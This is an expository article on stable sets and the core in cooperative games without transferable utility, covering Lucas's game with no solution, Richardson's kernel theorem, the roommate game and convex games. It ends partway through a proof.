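# Stable sets and farsighted stable sets in games without transferable utility: when they exist and when they contain a single payoff

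## NTU games and stable sets

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can gain by making binding agreements, and how they might divide the gain. The players may be firms, voters, or towns that share a water supply. A coalition is any group of players, from a single player to all of them together (the grand coalition). Theorists start from a list of what each coalition can secure for its members, rather than from individual moves as in chess or poker, and try to work out which outcomes would last.

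John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed the first general answer in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Their solution, now called a stable set, is a set of outcomes. No member of the set defeats another, and at least one member defeats each outcome outside it. Some games have infinitely many stable sets and some have none, and much depends on whether the players can freely divide what they earn.

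### What a coalition can get

In the simplest games, each coalition S has one number, v(S), the total that its members can earn and split in any way they like. These are games with transferable utility, or TU games. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, point out that this description relies on two separate assumptions. The players must be free to pay one another, and an extra unit of money must be worth the same to a player whatever else happens. Either assumption can fail without the other. For example, voters may value money in this way but be banned from buying votes. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, give an example in which two people do a job together, only one of them can receive the payment, and passing on a share incurs a bank fee, so one number no longer describes what the pair can have.

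In a game with non-transferable utility, or NTU game, each coalition S therefore has a set V(S) of payoff vectors instead of a single number v(S). A payoff vector lists one number per player, and it belongs to V(S) if the members of S can secure those payoffs for themselves. A TU game is the special case in which V(S) contains every vector whose entries add up to v(S) or less.

Two properties of V come up often. V(S) is comprehensive if, whenever S can secure a payoff vector, it can also secure any vector that gives each member the same or less. A game is superadditive if any two coalitions with no member in common can get by merging whatever they can get separately. Nearly everyone assumes comprehensiveness, since players can always throw something away. Superadditivity is a real restriction, since large groups sometimes do worse than small ones.

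An example from Kaneko and Wooders shows how much transferable utility can matter. Three voters choose between x and y by majority. Option x is worth 10 each to voters 1 and 2 and nothing to voter 3, while y is worth 15 to voter 3 and nothing to the others. If the voters may not pay one another, the only possible payoffs are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). If they may, then v({1,2}) = 20, v({1,3}) = v({2,3}) = 15 and v({1,2,3}) = 20. The payoff (5, 5, 10) is then also possible, because the voters can choose x and voters 1 and 2 can each pay 5 to voter 3.

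Aumann and Peleg (1960) extended the theory of stable sets to NTU games in a seven-page announcement, *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*. Aumann explained the reasoning more fully the following year in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. One outcome should defeat another when some coalition prefers it and the preference is "not idle", meaning that the coalition can achieve its part of the outcome. Applying this rule requires only the set V(S) of payoffs that each coalition S can achieve, not a single number for each coalition. Any solution that depends only on this rule therefore carries over unchanged.

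When an NTU game is built from a situation in which players choose strategies, "can secure" is ambiguous. It can mean that S has a single joint plan that yields the payoffs whatever the outsiders do, or only that S has a reply that yields them for each thing the outsiders might do, perhaps a different reply each time. In TU games the two readings agree, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In NTU games, as Aumann showed, they can produce different sets V(S), and so different games.

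### Imputations, dominance and the core

An imputation is an efficient payoff vector that gives each player at least what they can get alone. A vector is efficient if no other vector in V(N), the set for the grand coalition N, gives some player more and no player less. In the vote without side payments, the only imputations are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15).

Imputation y dominates imputation x if some coalition S can secure its part of y and every member of S gets strictly more in y than in x. This is called one-step dominance because the members of S compare y with x without considering what might happen next. They also ignore what players outside S get in y.

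The core is the set of imputations that no other imputation dominates. In a TU game, an imputation is in the core exactly when the members of every coalition S get at least v(S) between them. With side payments, the core of the voting game is empty. The three pairs would need 20, 15 and 15, a total of 50, and since each voter belongs to two pairs, the three voters would need at least 25 between them, but they have only 20. Without side payments, the core contains (10, 10, 0), because only voter 3 prefers y and voter 3 cannot bring it about alone.

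These definitions assume that the grand coalition forms, which is not always sensible. Suppose players 1 and 2 can get 1 each by working as a pair, and so can players 3 and 4. The grand coalition must choose between two projects, with payoffs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). No other coalition can get anyone above 0. The core is empty, since players 3 and 4 object to the first project and players 1 and 2 object to the second. But the sensible choice is to split into the two pairs, which gives everyone 1 and leaves no one with an objection.

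*The Farsighted Stable Set* (Ray and Vohra, 2013) handles this by defining an outcome as a state, which consists of a division of the players into coalitions and payoffs that each coalition can secure and cannot raise for one member without lowering another's. The coalition structure core is the set of states that no coalition can profitably upset in one step. Here it contains one payoff, (1, 1, 1, 1). In a superadditive game, allowing the players to split into coalitions adds no new payoffs, because the grand coalition can match whatever they get by splitting.

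### Stable sets

A set Z of imputations is internally stable if no member of Z dominates another member. It is externally stable if, for every imputation outside Z, some member of Z dominates it. A stable set has both properties. It must contain the whole core, because nothing dominates a core imputation, so leaving one out would violate external stability. It usually contains imputations outside the core as well.

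The standard example has three players, any two of whom can share 1. All three together can also share 1, and a single player gets 0. The core is empty: each pair would need 1, so the three players would need 1.5 between them. Yet the set

(0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5), (0, 0.5, 0.5)

is stable. For internal stability, compare any two of its members. One player gains by the change from the first to the second, one loses and one gets the same, and the gainer cannot secure 0.5 alone. For external stability, take any other imputation. If two players got 0.5 or more in it, it would have to be one of the three listed. So at least two players get less than 0.5, and those two can form a pair and take 0.5 each, which is the third player's bad luck and a member of the set.

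Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as a standard of behaviour. Here the standard is a custom that two people split the money equally and the third gets nothing, but the custom does not determine who the third is. Kaneko and Wooders describe a recurring situation in which a society has come to accept a stable set, and history determines both which set it accepts and which outcome in that set occurs.

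Other outcomes dominate the members of the stable set, and the custom has to survive this. For example, players 2 and 3 both prefer (0, 0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), and they can bring it about. But that imputation is outside the set, and (0.5, 0, 0.5) dominates it through players 1 and 3. Player 2, who gave up 0.5 in the hope of 0.6, ends up with nothing. This is a decent reason not to deviate, but the definition does not guarantee that a player who deviates always ends up worse off. John Harsanyi made this objection in 1974, and it led to farsighted dominance, in which players judge a move by where the chain of later moves ends.

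The example also shows why the definition is circular. Write I for the set of all imputations and dom(A) for everything that members of a set A dominate. The core is I minus dom(I). Anyone can take a single imputation, compare it with all the others, and get a final verdict. A stable set is a Z for which

Z = I − dom(Z),

and Z appears on both sides. Whether (0.5, 0.5, 0) is acceptable depends on whether (0, 0.6, 0.4) is, and the answer to that depends on the rest of the set. Somebody who asks whether an outcome is stable in this sense has not yet asked a complete question. The candidate has to be a whole set.

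A stable set therefore cannot be a proper subset of another stable set. Some member of the smaller set would dominate any extra member of the larger one, and the larger set would fail internal stability. So adding points to a failed candidate can make it stable only if the candidate fails external stability alone.

The choice of which payoffs count as possible also matters a good deal. The core is fairly robust to this choice. Aumann proved that restricting attention beforehand to efficient outcomes, or to outcomes that give each player at least what they get alone, doesn't change the core, as long as the set of outcomes the whole group can reach has flat faces. The result can fail when that set is curved, as Aumann shows with a three-player game. Kaneko and Wooders warn that a stable set can change drastically when the feasible payoffs change, because every new payoff left outside the set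 must be dominated by a payoff in it.

### Existence, uniqueness and single payoffs

The answers to three questions about a game are largely independent: whether it has a stable set, whether it has only one, and whether a stable set contains only one payoff.

Some games have no solution, although von Neumann and Morgenstern had found one in every case they tried. They wrote, in a passage that Ray and Vohra quote, that "there can, of course, be no concessions as regards existence" and that a game without a solution would force a fundamental change in the theory. Richard Stearns constructed an NTU game without a solution in 1964, and Lucas (1968) settled the harder TU case with a ten-player game in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*.

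Uniqueness is much rarer, and von Neumann and Morgenstern did not require it. The three-player game above has infinitely many stable sets. For any number c that is at least 0 and less than 0.5, all the imputations that give player 1 exactly c form a stable set. Within this set, player 2 gains only what player 3 loses, so no pair can both gain by moving from one imputation in the set to another, and internal stability holds. If an imputation outside the set gives player 1 more than c, players 2 and 3 have less than 1 − c between them, and both can gain by moving into the set. If it gives player 1 less than c, at least one of the other two must have less than 1 − c, since two payoffs of 1 − c or more would add up to over 1. That player and player 1 can both gain by moving into the set.

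With c = 0, the set contains (0, 0.6, 0.4) and excludes (0.5, 0.5, 0), while the three-point set does the reverse. Both are stable sets of the same game.

The opposite case is a game in which two players can share 1 but get 0 apart. Each can gain only at the other's expense, so no imputation dominates any other. The only stable set is therefore the set of all imputations, meaning every possible division of the money.

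A stable set with a single payoff u is much more demanding, because u alone has to dominate every other imputation. This is impossible in a TU game with any surplus to share. Some player i gets more in u than i could get alone. Shifting a little of i's payoff to another player gives another imputation. Only i prefers u to this new imputation, and i cannot secure u's payoff alone, so u does not dominate it. The same argument works in any NTU game where a small loss to one player allows a gain to others. Ray and Vohra say that only the most trivial games have single-payoff stable sets under one-step dominance.

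This leaves games with gaps between the possible payoffs. One is the vote without side payments, where (10, 10, 0) dominates (0, 0, 15) through voters 1 and 2, is itself undominated, and forms the only stable set by itself. If the voters can pay one another, the argument above applies and no single payoff is a stable set. A game can also have more than one single-payoff stable set. In the four-player game with two projects, (1, 1, 0, 0) dominates (0, 0, 1, 1) through players 1 and 2, and (0, 0, 1, 1) dominates (1, 1, 0, 0) through players 3 and 4. If the outcomes are imputations of the grand coalition, each payoff is a stable set on its own, but the two together are not a stable set.

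A stable set of states can have a single payoff and still contain several states. In the three-player game, players 1 and 2 can form a pair and take 0.5 each while player 3 stands alone, or all three can form one coalition with payoffs (0.5, 0.5, 0). These two states are payoff-equivalent, meaning that they give every player the same payoff. Ray and Vohra write [u] for the collection of all states with payoff u, so the members of a single-payoff stable set all belong to one such collection. These sets are no longer unusual when players are farsighted, because a payoff that cannot defeat another in one step may still defeat it through a chain of moves.

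## Testing for a stable set and proving that none exists

In most games the imputations form a continuum, but a game with gaps between the possible payoffs may have only a few. In that case, a mechanical test can determine whether a stable set exists. The test also shows what goes wrong when none exists, which helps with the continuous games later.

### A test for a finite list

The outcomes form a directed graph, with an arrow from x to y whenever y dominates x. Each arrow represents a move that some coalition can and wants to make. A stable set is a set of outcomes with no arrow between any two members and at least one arrow into the set from every outcome outside it. Graph theorists call such a set a kernel.

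The test has three steps:

1. Accept every outcome that has no arrow leaving it.
2. Delete every outcome that has an arrow to an accepted one.
3. Ignore the deleted outcomes from now on, along with their arrows, and return to step 1. Stop when a round accepts nothing new.

The first round accepts the core, and later rounds can accept outcomes outside it. Suppose players 1 and 2 can get (1, 2) as a pair, players 2 and 3 can get (1, 1) as a pair, and players 1 and 3 as a pair, or any player alone, can get only 0. All three together can choose (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) or (5, 0, 0). Then (1, 2, 0) dominates (0, 1, 1) through players 1 and 2, and (0, 1, 1) dominates (5, 0, 0) through players 2 and 3. No other domination holds, and (1, 2, 0) does not dominate (5, 0, 0) because player 1 would get less.

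The first round accepts (1, 2, 0) and deletes (0, 1, 1). That removes the only objection to (5, 0, 0), so the second round accepts it. The stable set contains (1, 2, 0) and (5, 0, 0), while the core contains only (1, 2, 0).

Every stable set must contain all accepted outcomes, because only deleted outcomes can dominate an accepted one. No stable set can contain a deleted outcome, because each deleted outcome conflicts with an accepted one. If the test ends with every outcome either accepted or deleted, the accepted outcomes form the only stable set.

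This always happens when the arrows contain no cycle. A path that follows the arrows from any outcome cannot return to an earlier one, and the list is finite, so the path must reach an outcome with no arrow leaving it. Each round therefore has at least one outcome to accept. Richardson's *On Weakly Ordered Systems* (1946) credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with the result that a list without cycles has exactly one stable set.

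If the test stops early, every leftover outcome has an arrow to another leftover outcome, so the leftovers contain a cycle. No arrow connects a leftover outcome with an accepted one in either direction. The stable sets of the full list are therefore the accepted outcomes plus any stable set of the leftovers, so we can study the leftovers separately.

### When cycles matter

Richardson gives the two simplest cases. A ring of three outcomes, each with one arrow to the next, has no stable set. A ring of four has two stable sets, each made up of two opposite outcomes. Two outcomes that dominate each other, like the two projects in the four-player game above, form a ring of two, and each is a stable set by itself.

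These cases differ in whether the cycle has an odd or even number of outcomes. The general form of Richardson's theorem is that a finite list with no odd cycle has at least one stable set, and the proof extends the test.

Two outcomes are in the same group if a path of arrows leads from each to the other. At least one group has no arrow leaving it, since otherwise we could go from group to group until we returned to one we had left, and those groups would be a single group. If this group contains one outcome, we accept it as before. If it is larger, we choose an outcome p in it and colour each outcome in the group white if some path from p reaches it in an even number of arrows, and black if some path reaches it in an odd number.

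No outcome gets both colours. If one did, either the even path or the odd path, together with a path back to p, would make a round trip of odd length. Any round trip breaks up into cycles, so at least one would be odd. Every arrow in the group therefore joins outcomes of different colours, and every white outcome has an arrow to a black one. The procedure accepts the black outcomes, deletes everything that has an arrow to them, and repeats with whatever is left.

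We could choose the white outcomes instead of the black ones. So if the test stops early and the remaining outcomes contain no odd cycle, there are at least two stable sets.

The theorem in Richardson's 1946 paper was weaker because it counted a loop as a cycle even if its arrows pointed in different directions. It therefore did not apply to any list in which x dominates y, y dominates z, and x also dominates z, a restriction Richardson called too severe for the theory of games. The later theorem counts a loop as a cycle only if all its arrows point the same way around.

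A stable set can exist even when there is an odd cycle. *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (Langlois and Meunier, 2025) restates a result of Sands, Sauer and Woodrow that gives one sufficient condition. Suppose every arrow is coloured red or blue so that whenever an arrow leads from x to y and another of the same colour leads from y to z, an arrow of that colour also leads from x to z. Then a kernel exists and can be found quickly.

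Dominance through a fixed coalition S is transitive. If the members of S prefer y to x and z to y, they prefer z to x, and they can secure their part of z. So if all the arrows in a finite list come from only two coalitions, the list has a stable set, even if it contains cycles. In a three-player game, neither a single player nor the grand coalition can produce an arrow between two imputations, so such a game with finitely many imputations can lack a stable set only if all three pairs produce arrows.

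Galeana-Sánchez and Neumann-Lara showed that a stable set also exists if every odd cycle has two extra arrows between its own members that end at neighbouring outcomes on the cycle. For a ring of three, this means that two of the three arrows also run in reverse, so one outcome dominates both of the others and is a stable set by itself. Langlois and Meunier weaken the condition for longer cycles, but they point out that neither version gives an efficient way to find the stable set, and that it is unclear how hard the condition is to check.

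Deciding whether an arbitrary diagram of arrows has a kernel is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large diagram, and there probably isn't one. When there are only a few outcomes, we can pick one on a cycle, suppose that it is in the stable set, and work out what follows for the others, then do the same supposing that it is not.

### The roommate game

The roommate game in Ray and Vohra (2015), *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"*, contains a ring of three. Any two of three players can share a room. The payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 are (3, 2, 0) if 1 and 2 share, (0, 3, 2) if 2 and 3 share, and (2, 0, 3) if 1 and 3 share. So player 1 would rather live with 2, player 2 with 3, and player 3 with 1.

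The grand coalition can do nothing better than let one pair form, which leaves three imputations: (3, 2, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 3). They dominate one another as follows:

- (0, 3, 2) dominates (3, 2, 0), because player 2 goes from 2 to 3 and player 3 from 0 to 2.
- (2, 0, 3) dominates (0, 3, 2), because player 3 goes from 2 to 3 and player 1 from 0 to 2.
- (3, 2, 0) dominates (2, 0, 3), because player 1 goes from 2 to 3 and player 2 from 0 to 2.

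None of the three outcomes dominates the one that dominates it. The core is empty, so the test stops before accepting any outcome. Any set of two or more outcomes contains one that dominates another. Any set of one outcome fails to dominate one of the other two; for example, (3, 2, 0) does not dominate (0, 3, 2). So there is no stable set.

Stable sets depend on which payoffs count as possible, so we check that the result does not rely on listing only three. Suppose we also allow wasteful outcomes, in which players throw away part of what they could have, and let K be a stable set in this larger collection. An outcome that dominates (3, 2, 0) must give player 2 more than 2 and player 3 more than 0. This is possible only if players 2 and 3 share a room, so player 1 gets 0.

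If (3, 2, 0) were in K, then (0, 3, 2) would not be, and some member of K would have to dominate (0, 3, 2). That member would give player 3 more than 2 and player 1 a positive amount, leaving player 2 with 0. But (3, 2, 0) dominates every such outcome through players 1 and 2, which contradicts internal stability. So (3, 2, 0) is not in K, and by the same argument neither are the other two. K must then contain an outcome that dominates (3, 2, 0) and another that dominates (0, 3, 2). The first gives player 1 nothing and player 3 at most 2, while the second gives player 1 a positive amount and player 3 more than 2. So the second dominates the first through players 1 and 3, and K is not internally stable.

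A small change gives the game a nonempty core but still no stable set. Suppose the three players can also act together to get (2.5, 2.5, 2.5). This outcome is in the core because one member of any pair can get at most 2 when the pair acts alone. It dominates none of the other three outcomes, since no pair can secure 2.5 for both members and some player already gets 3 in each of those outcomes. The test therefore accepts the new outcome, deletes nothing, and stops at the ring formed by the other three.

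### Stearns, and what happens without gaps

The argument from the ring depends on there being no outcomes between the three. Suppose the players in the original game can also draw lots, so that V(N) contains every average of the three payoffs. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of (0, 3, 2) and a one-third chance of (2, 0, 3) pays (2/3, 2, 7/3) on average. This dominates (0, 3, 2) through players 1 and 3, and (3, 2, 0) does not dominate it, because player 2 gets 2 in both. So the argument that excluded (3, 2, 0) from K no longer works. We cannot determine from the ring alone whether a game with such a V(N) always has a stable set.

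In the early 1960s, game theorists were debating which conditions to impose on V. Stearns's NTU game, mentioned earlier, appeared during this debate in *On the axioms for a cooperative game without side payments* (1964), which drew on the work of Aumann and Peleg. Later writers have generally used the roommate game to make the same point, since anyone can check it in a minute or two. Neither example shows anything about games in which players can pay one another.

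### Why side payments make a counterexample harder

If the roommates can make side payments, each pair has 5 to divide. This is the three-player game from the previous section with 5 in place of 1, and (2.5, 2.5, 0), (2.5, 0, 2.5) and (0, 2.5, 2.5) form a stable set. The outcomes that formed the ring are still possible, but the stable set dominates all of them. For example, players 2 and 3 leave (3, 2, 0) to take 2.5 each. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, guesses that Lucas may have begun by looking for a ring of three imputations in a TU game and found that other dominance relations kept interfering.

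However, a TU game with any surplus has infinitely many imputations, and in an infinite collection a stable set can fail to exist even without a cycle. Suppose each outcome in an endless sequence dominates all the earlier ones and no others. A stable set could not contain two of these outcomes, since the later would dominate the earlier, and if it contained only one, it would not dominate the next. Lucas's game combines an endless sequence of this kind with a rotation among three regions.

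### Lucas's ten-player game

Lucas first described the game in a RAND Corporation memorandum of November 1967, and then in a three-page article, *A game with no solution* (1968). Players 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are partnered with players 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 respectively. The coalitions can earn the following amounts.

| Coalitions | Value |
|---|---|
| All ten players | 5 |
| {1,3,5,7,9} | 4 |
| {3,5,7,9}, {1,5,7,9}, {1,3,7,9} | 3 |
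| {1,3,7}, {1,5,7}, {3,5,7}, {1,3,9}, {1,5,9}, {3,5,9} | 2 |
| {1,4,7,9}, {3,6,7,9}, {2,5,7,9} | 2 |
| {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, {9,10} | 1 |
| Every other coalition | 0 |

(Ray and Vohra's list also gives {6,7} the value 1. That looks like a slip, since it is not in the lists that other authors give.)

In the core, each of the five partnerships must get at least 1, and there is only 5 to share, so each gets exactly 1. The odd players must also get at least 4 between them, which leaves at most 1 in total for their partners. Any split that meets these conditions also satisfies all the other coalitions. Diamantoudi and Xue (2005), in *Lucas' Counter Example Revisited*, state the core in this form.

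Every stable set contains the core, so it cannot contain anything that the core dominates. The core dominates an imputation in either of two situations:

- Some partnership gets less than 1. The partners can take 1 between them, with both gaining, and a core imputation can provide this by giving 1 to each of the other four odd players.
- There is a coalition T of odd players, worth one less than the number of its members, in which every member gets less than 1 and the members together get less than T's value. A core imputation can divide T's value so that they all gain, and give 1 to each odd player outside T. All ten of the all-odd coalitions in the table have a value of this kind.

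The difficulty comes from imputations in three regions, E1, E3 and E5. In all three, every partnership gets exactly 1, and players 7 and 9 together get less than 1. Player 1 gets less than 1 in E1, player 3 in E3 and player 5 in E5, while the other two of these three players get 1 each.

An imputation y in E3 dominates an imputation x in E1 through {1,4,7,9}. Player 1 moves up to 1. Player 4, who had nothing in x because player 3 had the whole of their partnership's 1, now gets something. Players 7 and 9 must both gain too. The four of them can secure this if their payoffs in y add up to at most 2, and this works out as

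y₇ + y₉ ≤ y₃.

Similarly, imputations in E5 dominate imputations in E3 through {3,6,7,9}, and imputations in E1 dominate imputations in E5 through {2,5,7,9}. In the example chain below, each row dominates the row above it, and each even player gets 1 minus the partner's payoff.

| Region | Player 1 | Player 3 | Player 5 | Player 7 | Player 9 | Coalition that moves here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
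| E1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| E3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | {1,4,7,9} |
| E5 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | {3,6,7,9} |
| E1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | {2,5,7,9} |

Nisan compares this to a game of hot potato. One of players 1, 3 and 5 always gets less than 1 and can pass the loss to another of them, and players 7 and 9 gain each time.

### The proof that no stable set exists

The proof also uses the fact that if y dominates an imputation x in E1, then either y is in E3 or the core dominates y. So if a stable set excludes an imputation in E1, any member of the set that dominates it must be in E3.

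If some partnership gets less than 1 in y, the core dominates y, so suppose that they all get exactly 1. Then nobody gets more than 1 in y. Players 3 and 5 already have 1 in x and cannot gain, and two partners cannot both gain. The only coalition with a positive value that is left is {1,4,7,9}. Player 4 has to gain, so y₃ is less than 1. The four must be able to afford their payoffs, so

y₁ + y₇ + y₉ ≤ 1 + y₃.

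This leaves six cases.

| Payoffs in y | Coalition through which the core dominates y |
|---|---|
| Player 7 gets 1 | {1,3,9} |
| Player 9 gets 1 | {1,3,7} |
| Players 1, 5, 7 and 9 all get less than 1 | {1,3,5,7,9} |
| Player 5 gets 1; players 1, 7 and 9 get less | {1,3,7,9} |
| Player 1 gets 1; players 5, 7 and 9 get less | {3,5,7,9} |
| Players 1 and 5 get 1; players 7 and 9 get less | None: y is in E3 |

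Every row uses the inequality. In the first, it becomes y₁ + y₉ ≤ y₃, so players 1, 3 and 9 together get at most 2y₃, which is less than the 2 they can earn as a coalition. In the fourth, players 1, 3, 7 and 9 get at most 1 + 2y₃, which is less than 3. In the last row, the inequality becomes y₇ + y₉ ≤ y₃, so players 7 and 9 together get less than 1, as the definition of E3 requires. The same argument holds for the other two regions, because the game is unchanged if players 1, 3 and 5 rotate roles and their partners do the same. So within a stable set, only members of E5 can dominate an imputation in E3, and only members of E1 can dominate one in E5.

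Now suppose that there is a stable set K. It must contain something from the three regions, because otherwise nothing in K would dominate an imputation in E1. By the rotation, we may assume that K contains some x in E1. The contradiction then takes a few steps, which follow Nisan's argument:

1. Choose a y in E3 that dominates x. By internal stability, y is not in K.
2. So some member of K dominates y. It must be some z in E5 that gives players 7 and 9 more than y does.
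3. Choose a w in E1 that dominates z. Again, w is not in K.
4. So some v in K dominates w. It must be in E3, and it gives players 7 and 9 more than w does, and therefore more than x does.

But then v also dominates x. Player 1 gets 1 in v, player 4 gets a positive amount, and players 7 and 9 gain. The coalition {1,4,7,9} can achieve v because it is the same coalition that moves from w to v. Since v and x are both in K, this domination violates internal stability, so K cannot exist.

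Because x₇ + x₉ < 1, we can always choose a suitable y in step 1 and a suitable w in step 3. Nisan's version leaves out the condition y₇ + y₉ ≤ y₃, but the conclusion is the same once we put it back.

Players 7 and 9 gain at each step, so no chain within the three regions ever returns to the imputation where it started. The test would therefore find exactly one stable set in any finite list of imputations from these regions. Lucas's game has no stable set because the chains never end and the rotation has three regions. With two regions, a stable set could contain all of one and none of the other, provided that each imputation in the excluded region was dominated by one in the included region.

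In 1969, Lucas published the full proof that his game has no stable set, with a map of the whole space of imputations. The game does have a farsighted stable set, so the nonexistence is specific to players who look one step ahead.

### A core, a market and still no stable set

A game can have a core but no stable set, even with side payments. Lucas's game has no stable set, although its core is large and includes the imputation that gives 1 to each odd player. Lucas and Rabie (1982), in *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores*, showed that some games with 14 or more players have neither a stable set nor a core.

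The table of values looks contrived, which raises the question of whether any economic situation could produce it. *On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968) takes up this question for markets in which traders start with bundles of goods and can also pay one another in money. Each trader's utility is a continuous, concave function of the goods, plus the money. A coalition's value is the most total utility its members can get by trading among themselves. Shapley and Shubik proved that these markets produce exactly the totally balanced games, which are those in which the whole game has a nonempty core and so does the smaller game that any coalition would play by itself.

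They also showed how to turn any game into a market. Each player starts with one unit of a personal good, which we can think of as the player's time. Each coalition S has an activity that earns v(S) if all its members work at it full time, and a proportional amount if they all give it the same fraction of their time. The utility of a bundle of players' time is the most it can earn when divided among these activities.

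The resulting market may give some coalitions more than they had in the original game, because their members can now split their time. But if the original game has a core, the two games have the same imputations and the same dominance relations. Suppose that coalition R can obtain its part of an imputation in the market. R's earnings come from a mixture of activities by coalitions inside R. If each of those coalitions got more in the imputation than its own activity earns, R would get more than it can earn. So at least one of them can obtain its own part in the original game and raise the same objection there. The two games therefore have the same stable sets, and if one has none, neither does the other.

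Applied to Lucas's game, this gives a market with ten traders, ten goods and money that has no stable set. In the production version, ten entrepreneurs each own one unit of a different raw material, and there are 18 processes for turning the materials into a single consumer good. For example, one unit each of materials 1 and 2 makes one unit of the good, and one unit each of materials 1, 4, 7 and 9 makes two. Shapley and Shubik also asked whether such markets could be told apart from ordinary ones in advance, and concluded that there were "no outwardly distinguishing features".

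## Games guaranteed to have a stable set under one-step dominance

The test ends after its first round, which accepts the core, if core payoffs dominate every imputation outside the core. Core payoffs never dominate one another, so the core is a stable set. It is also the only one, because every stable set contains the core and no stable set can be a proper subset of another. Game theorists call such a core stable. The quickest way to find a stable set is therefore to check whether the game belongs to a class whose cores are always stable.

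### Convex games

A TU game is convex if

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T)

for any two coalitions S and T, where the empty coalition earns 0. This means that a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to any smaller coalition inside it. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that the core of a convex game is its only stable set.

To see why, take an imputation y outside the core. We can build a core payoff x that dominates it:

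1. Some coalitions get less in y than they can earn. Let S be one that contains no smaller coalition of this kind. Give its members their payoffs in y, plus equal shares of the amount that S is missing. They now have v(S) between them, each has gained, and no smaller coalition inside S can object.
2. Let the other players join one at a time. Pay each of them the amount by which they raise the value of the group.

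The result x dominates y through S, so we only need to check that x is in the core. Suppose that no coalition inside the current group G can object, and that player j joins. Let T be a coalition in the enlarged group that includes j. Convexity, applied to T and G, gives

v(T) ≤ v(T without j) + v(G with j) − v(G).

The other members of T already get at least v(T without j), and j gets v(G with j) − v(G), so T cannot object either.

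Convexity matters only in the second step, which extends a payoff that nobody in S can object to into a core payoff for everyone. A game is extendable if this is possible for every coalition S. Grabisch and Sudhölter (2020), in *Characterization of TU games with stable cores by nested balancedness*, credit Kikuta and Shapley with the result that every extendable game has a stable core. Extendability is weaker than convexity, but it is still not necessary for a stable core.

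A game with a nonempty core may still have a core that is not stable. Suppose three players can share 1, any pair can earn α, and a single player earns 0. The game is convex if α is at most 1/2, and its core is nonempty if α is at most 2/3. When α is between these values, the core is nonempty but not stable. With α = 0.6, each player gets at most 0.4 in the core, since the other two must get at least 0.6. The imputation (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) is outside the core, because player 3 and either of the others together get only 0.55. But no core payoff dominates it, because players 1 and 2 already get more than 0.4 and player 3 cannot improve alone.

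### Testing whether a TU core is stable

Gillies showed in 1959 that if the core is stable, then for each player some core payoff gives that player only what they can earn alone. Suppose that the lowest core payoff of player i is m, and that i earns less than m alone. Take a core payoff x that gives i exactly m, and move a little from i to everyone else. The result is outside the core, so if the core were stable, some core payoff z would dominate it through some coalition. That coalition must include someone other than i, since i alone cannot secure m. Its members would together get more in z than in x. But x already gives them at least as much as they can earn together, so they cannot secure z. In the example with α = 0.6, the lowest core payoff of each player is 0.2, which is more than they can earn alone, so the core is not stable.

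Passing the check does not guarantee stability. Grabisch and Sudhölter analyse a five-player game that we can describe in terms of gloves. Player 1 has two left gloves, player 2 has one left glove, and players 3, 4 and 5 have one right glove each. Each matched pair is worth 1. The core payoffs are

(2t, t, 1 − t, 1 − t, 1 − t), for t between 0 and 1,

where t is the price of a left glove. Every player gets 0 at one end of this range, so the game passes.

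The imputation (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) shows that the core is not stable. Only two coalitions have an objection to it: players 1, 3 and 4, and players 1, 3 and 5. Each could make two pairs, worth 2, but gets only 1.5. Player 1 would gain from a core payoff only if t were above 0.5, and players 4 and 5 only if t were below 0.5, so no core payoff dominates this imputation.

Grabisch and Sudhölter's main result is a test that settles the question for every TU game with a core. It builds on a theorem by Bondareva and Shapley that a core exists exactly when a finite list of inequalities holds. Each inequality requires the value of the whole group, v(N), to be at least a weighted sum of the values of overlapping coalitions that cover every player equally. For example, a three-player game has a core only if v(N) is at least half the combined value of the three pairs.

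Stability is harder to check because every imputation outside the core must be dominated by some core payoff. Grabisch and Sudhölter sort the payoffs outside the core into finitely many regions, according to which coalitions get less than they can earn. For a single payoff, whether some core payoff dominates it can be decided by checking a finite list of inequalities of the Bondareva–Shapley kind. Applying the same method again gives conditions that cover every payoff in a region at once. The core is stable exactly when all these conditions hold.

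The number of conditions grows very quickly with the number of players, so it makes sense to try the simpler checks first. Even if the answer is negative, the game may still have some other stable set.

### Ordinal convex games

The NTU version of convexity is defined by what coalitions can secure, since there are no values to add up. A game is ordinal convex if, whenever two coalitions S and T can each secure their part of a payoff vector x, S ∪ T or S ∩ T can secure its part too. If S and T have no members in common, S ∪ T must be able to do so.

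Every convex TU game meets this condition. The worths of S and T add up to at most the worths of S ∪ T and S ∩ T, so if S and T can each secure their members' payoffs in x, at least one of S ∪ T and S ∩ T can too. The roommate game from the previous section fails the condition at x = (3, 2, 2). Players 1 and 2 can secure (3, 2), and players 2 and 3 can secure (2, 2) by getting (3, 2) and discarding some of player 2's payoff. But player 2 cannot get 2 alone, and the three players cannot get (3, 2, 2) together.

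In *A proof that the core of an ordinal convex game…*, Peleg (1986) extended Shapley's result for convex games with transferable utility by proving that the core of an ordinal convex game is also a stable set. According to Peleg and Sudhölter (2014), in *On Bargaining Sets of Convex NTU Games*, Vilkov introduced ordinal convex games in 1977, and Greenberg showed in 1985 that their cores are never empty.

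We can prove the theorem with an argument like Shapley's. Let S be a smallest coalition that objects to y, and raise its members' payoffs equally until S cannot secure a further equal increase. Call the resulting payoffs a. No smaller coalition inside S can secure its part of a.

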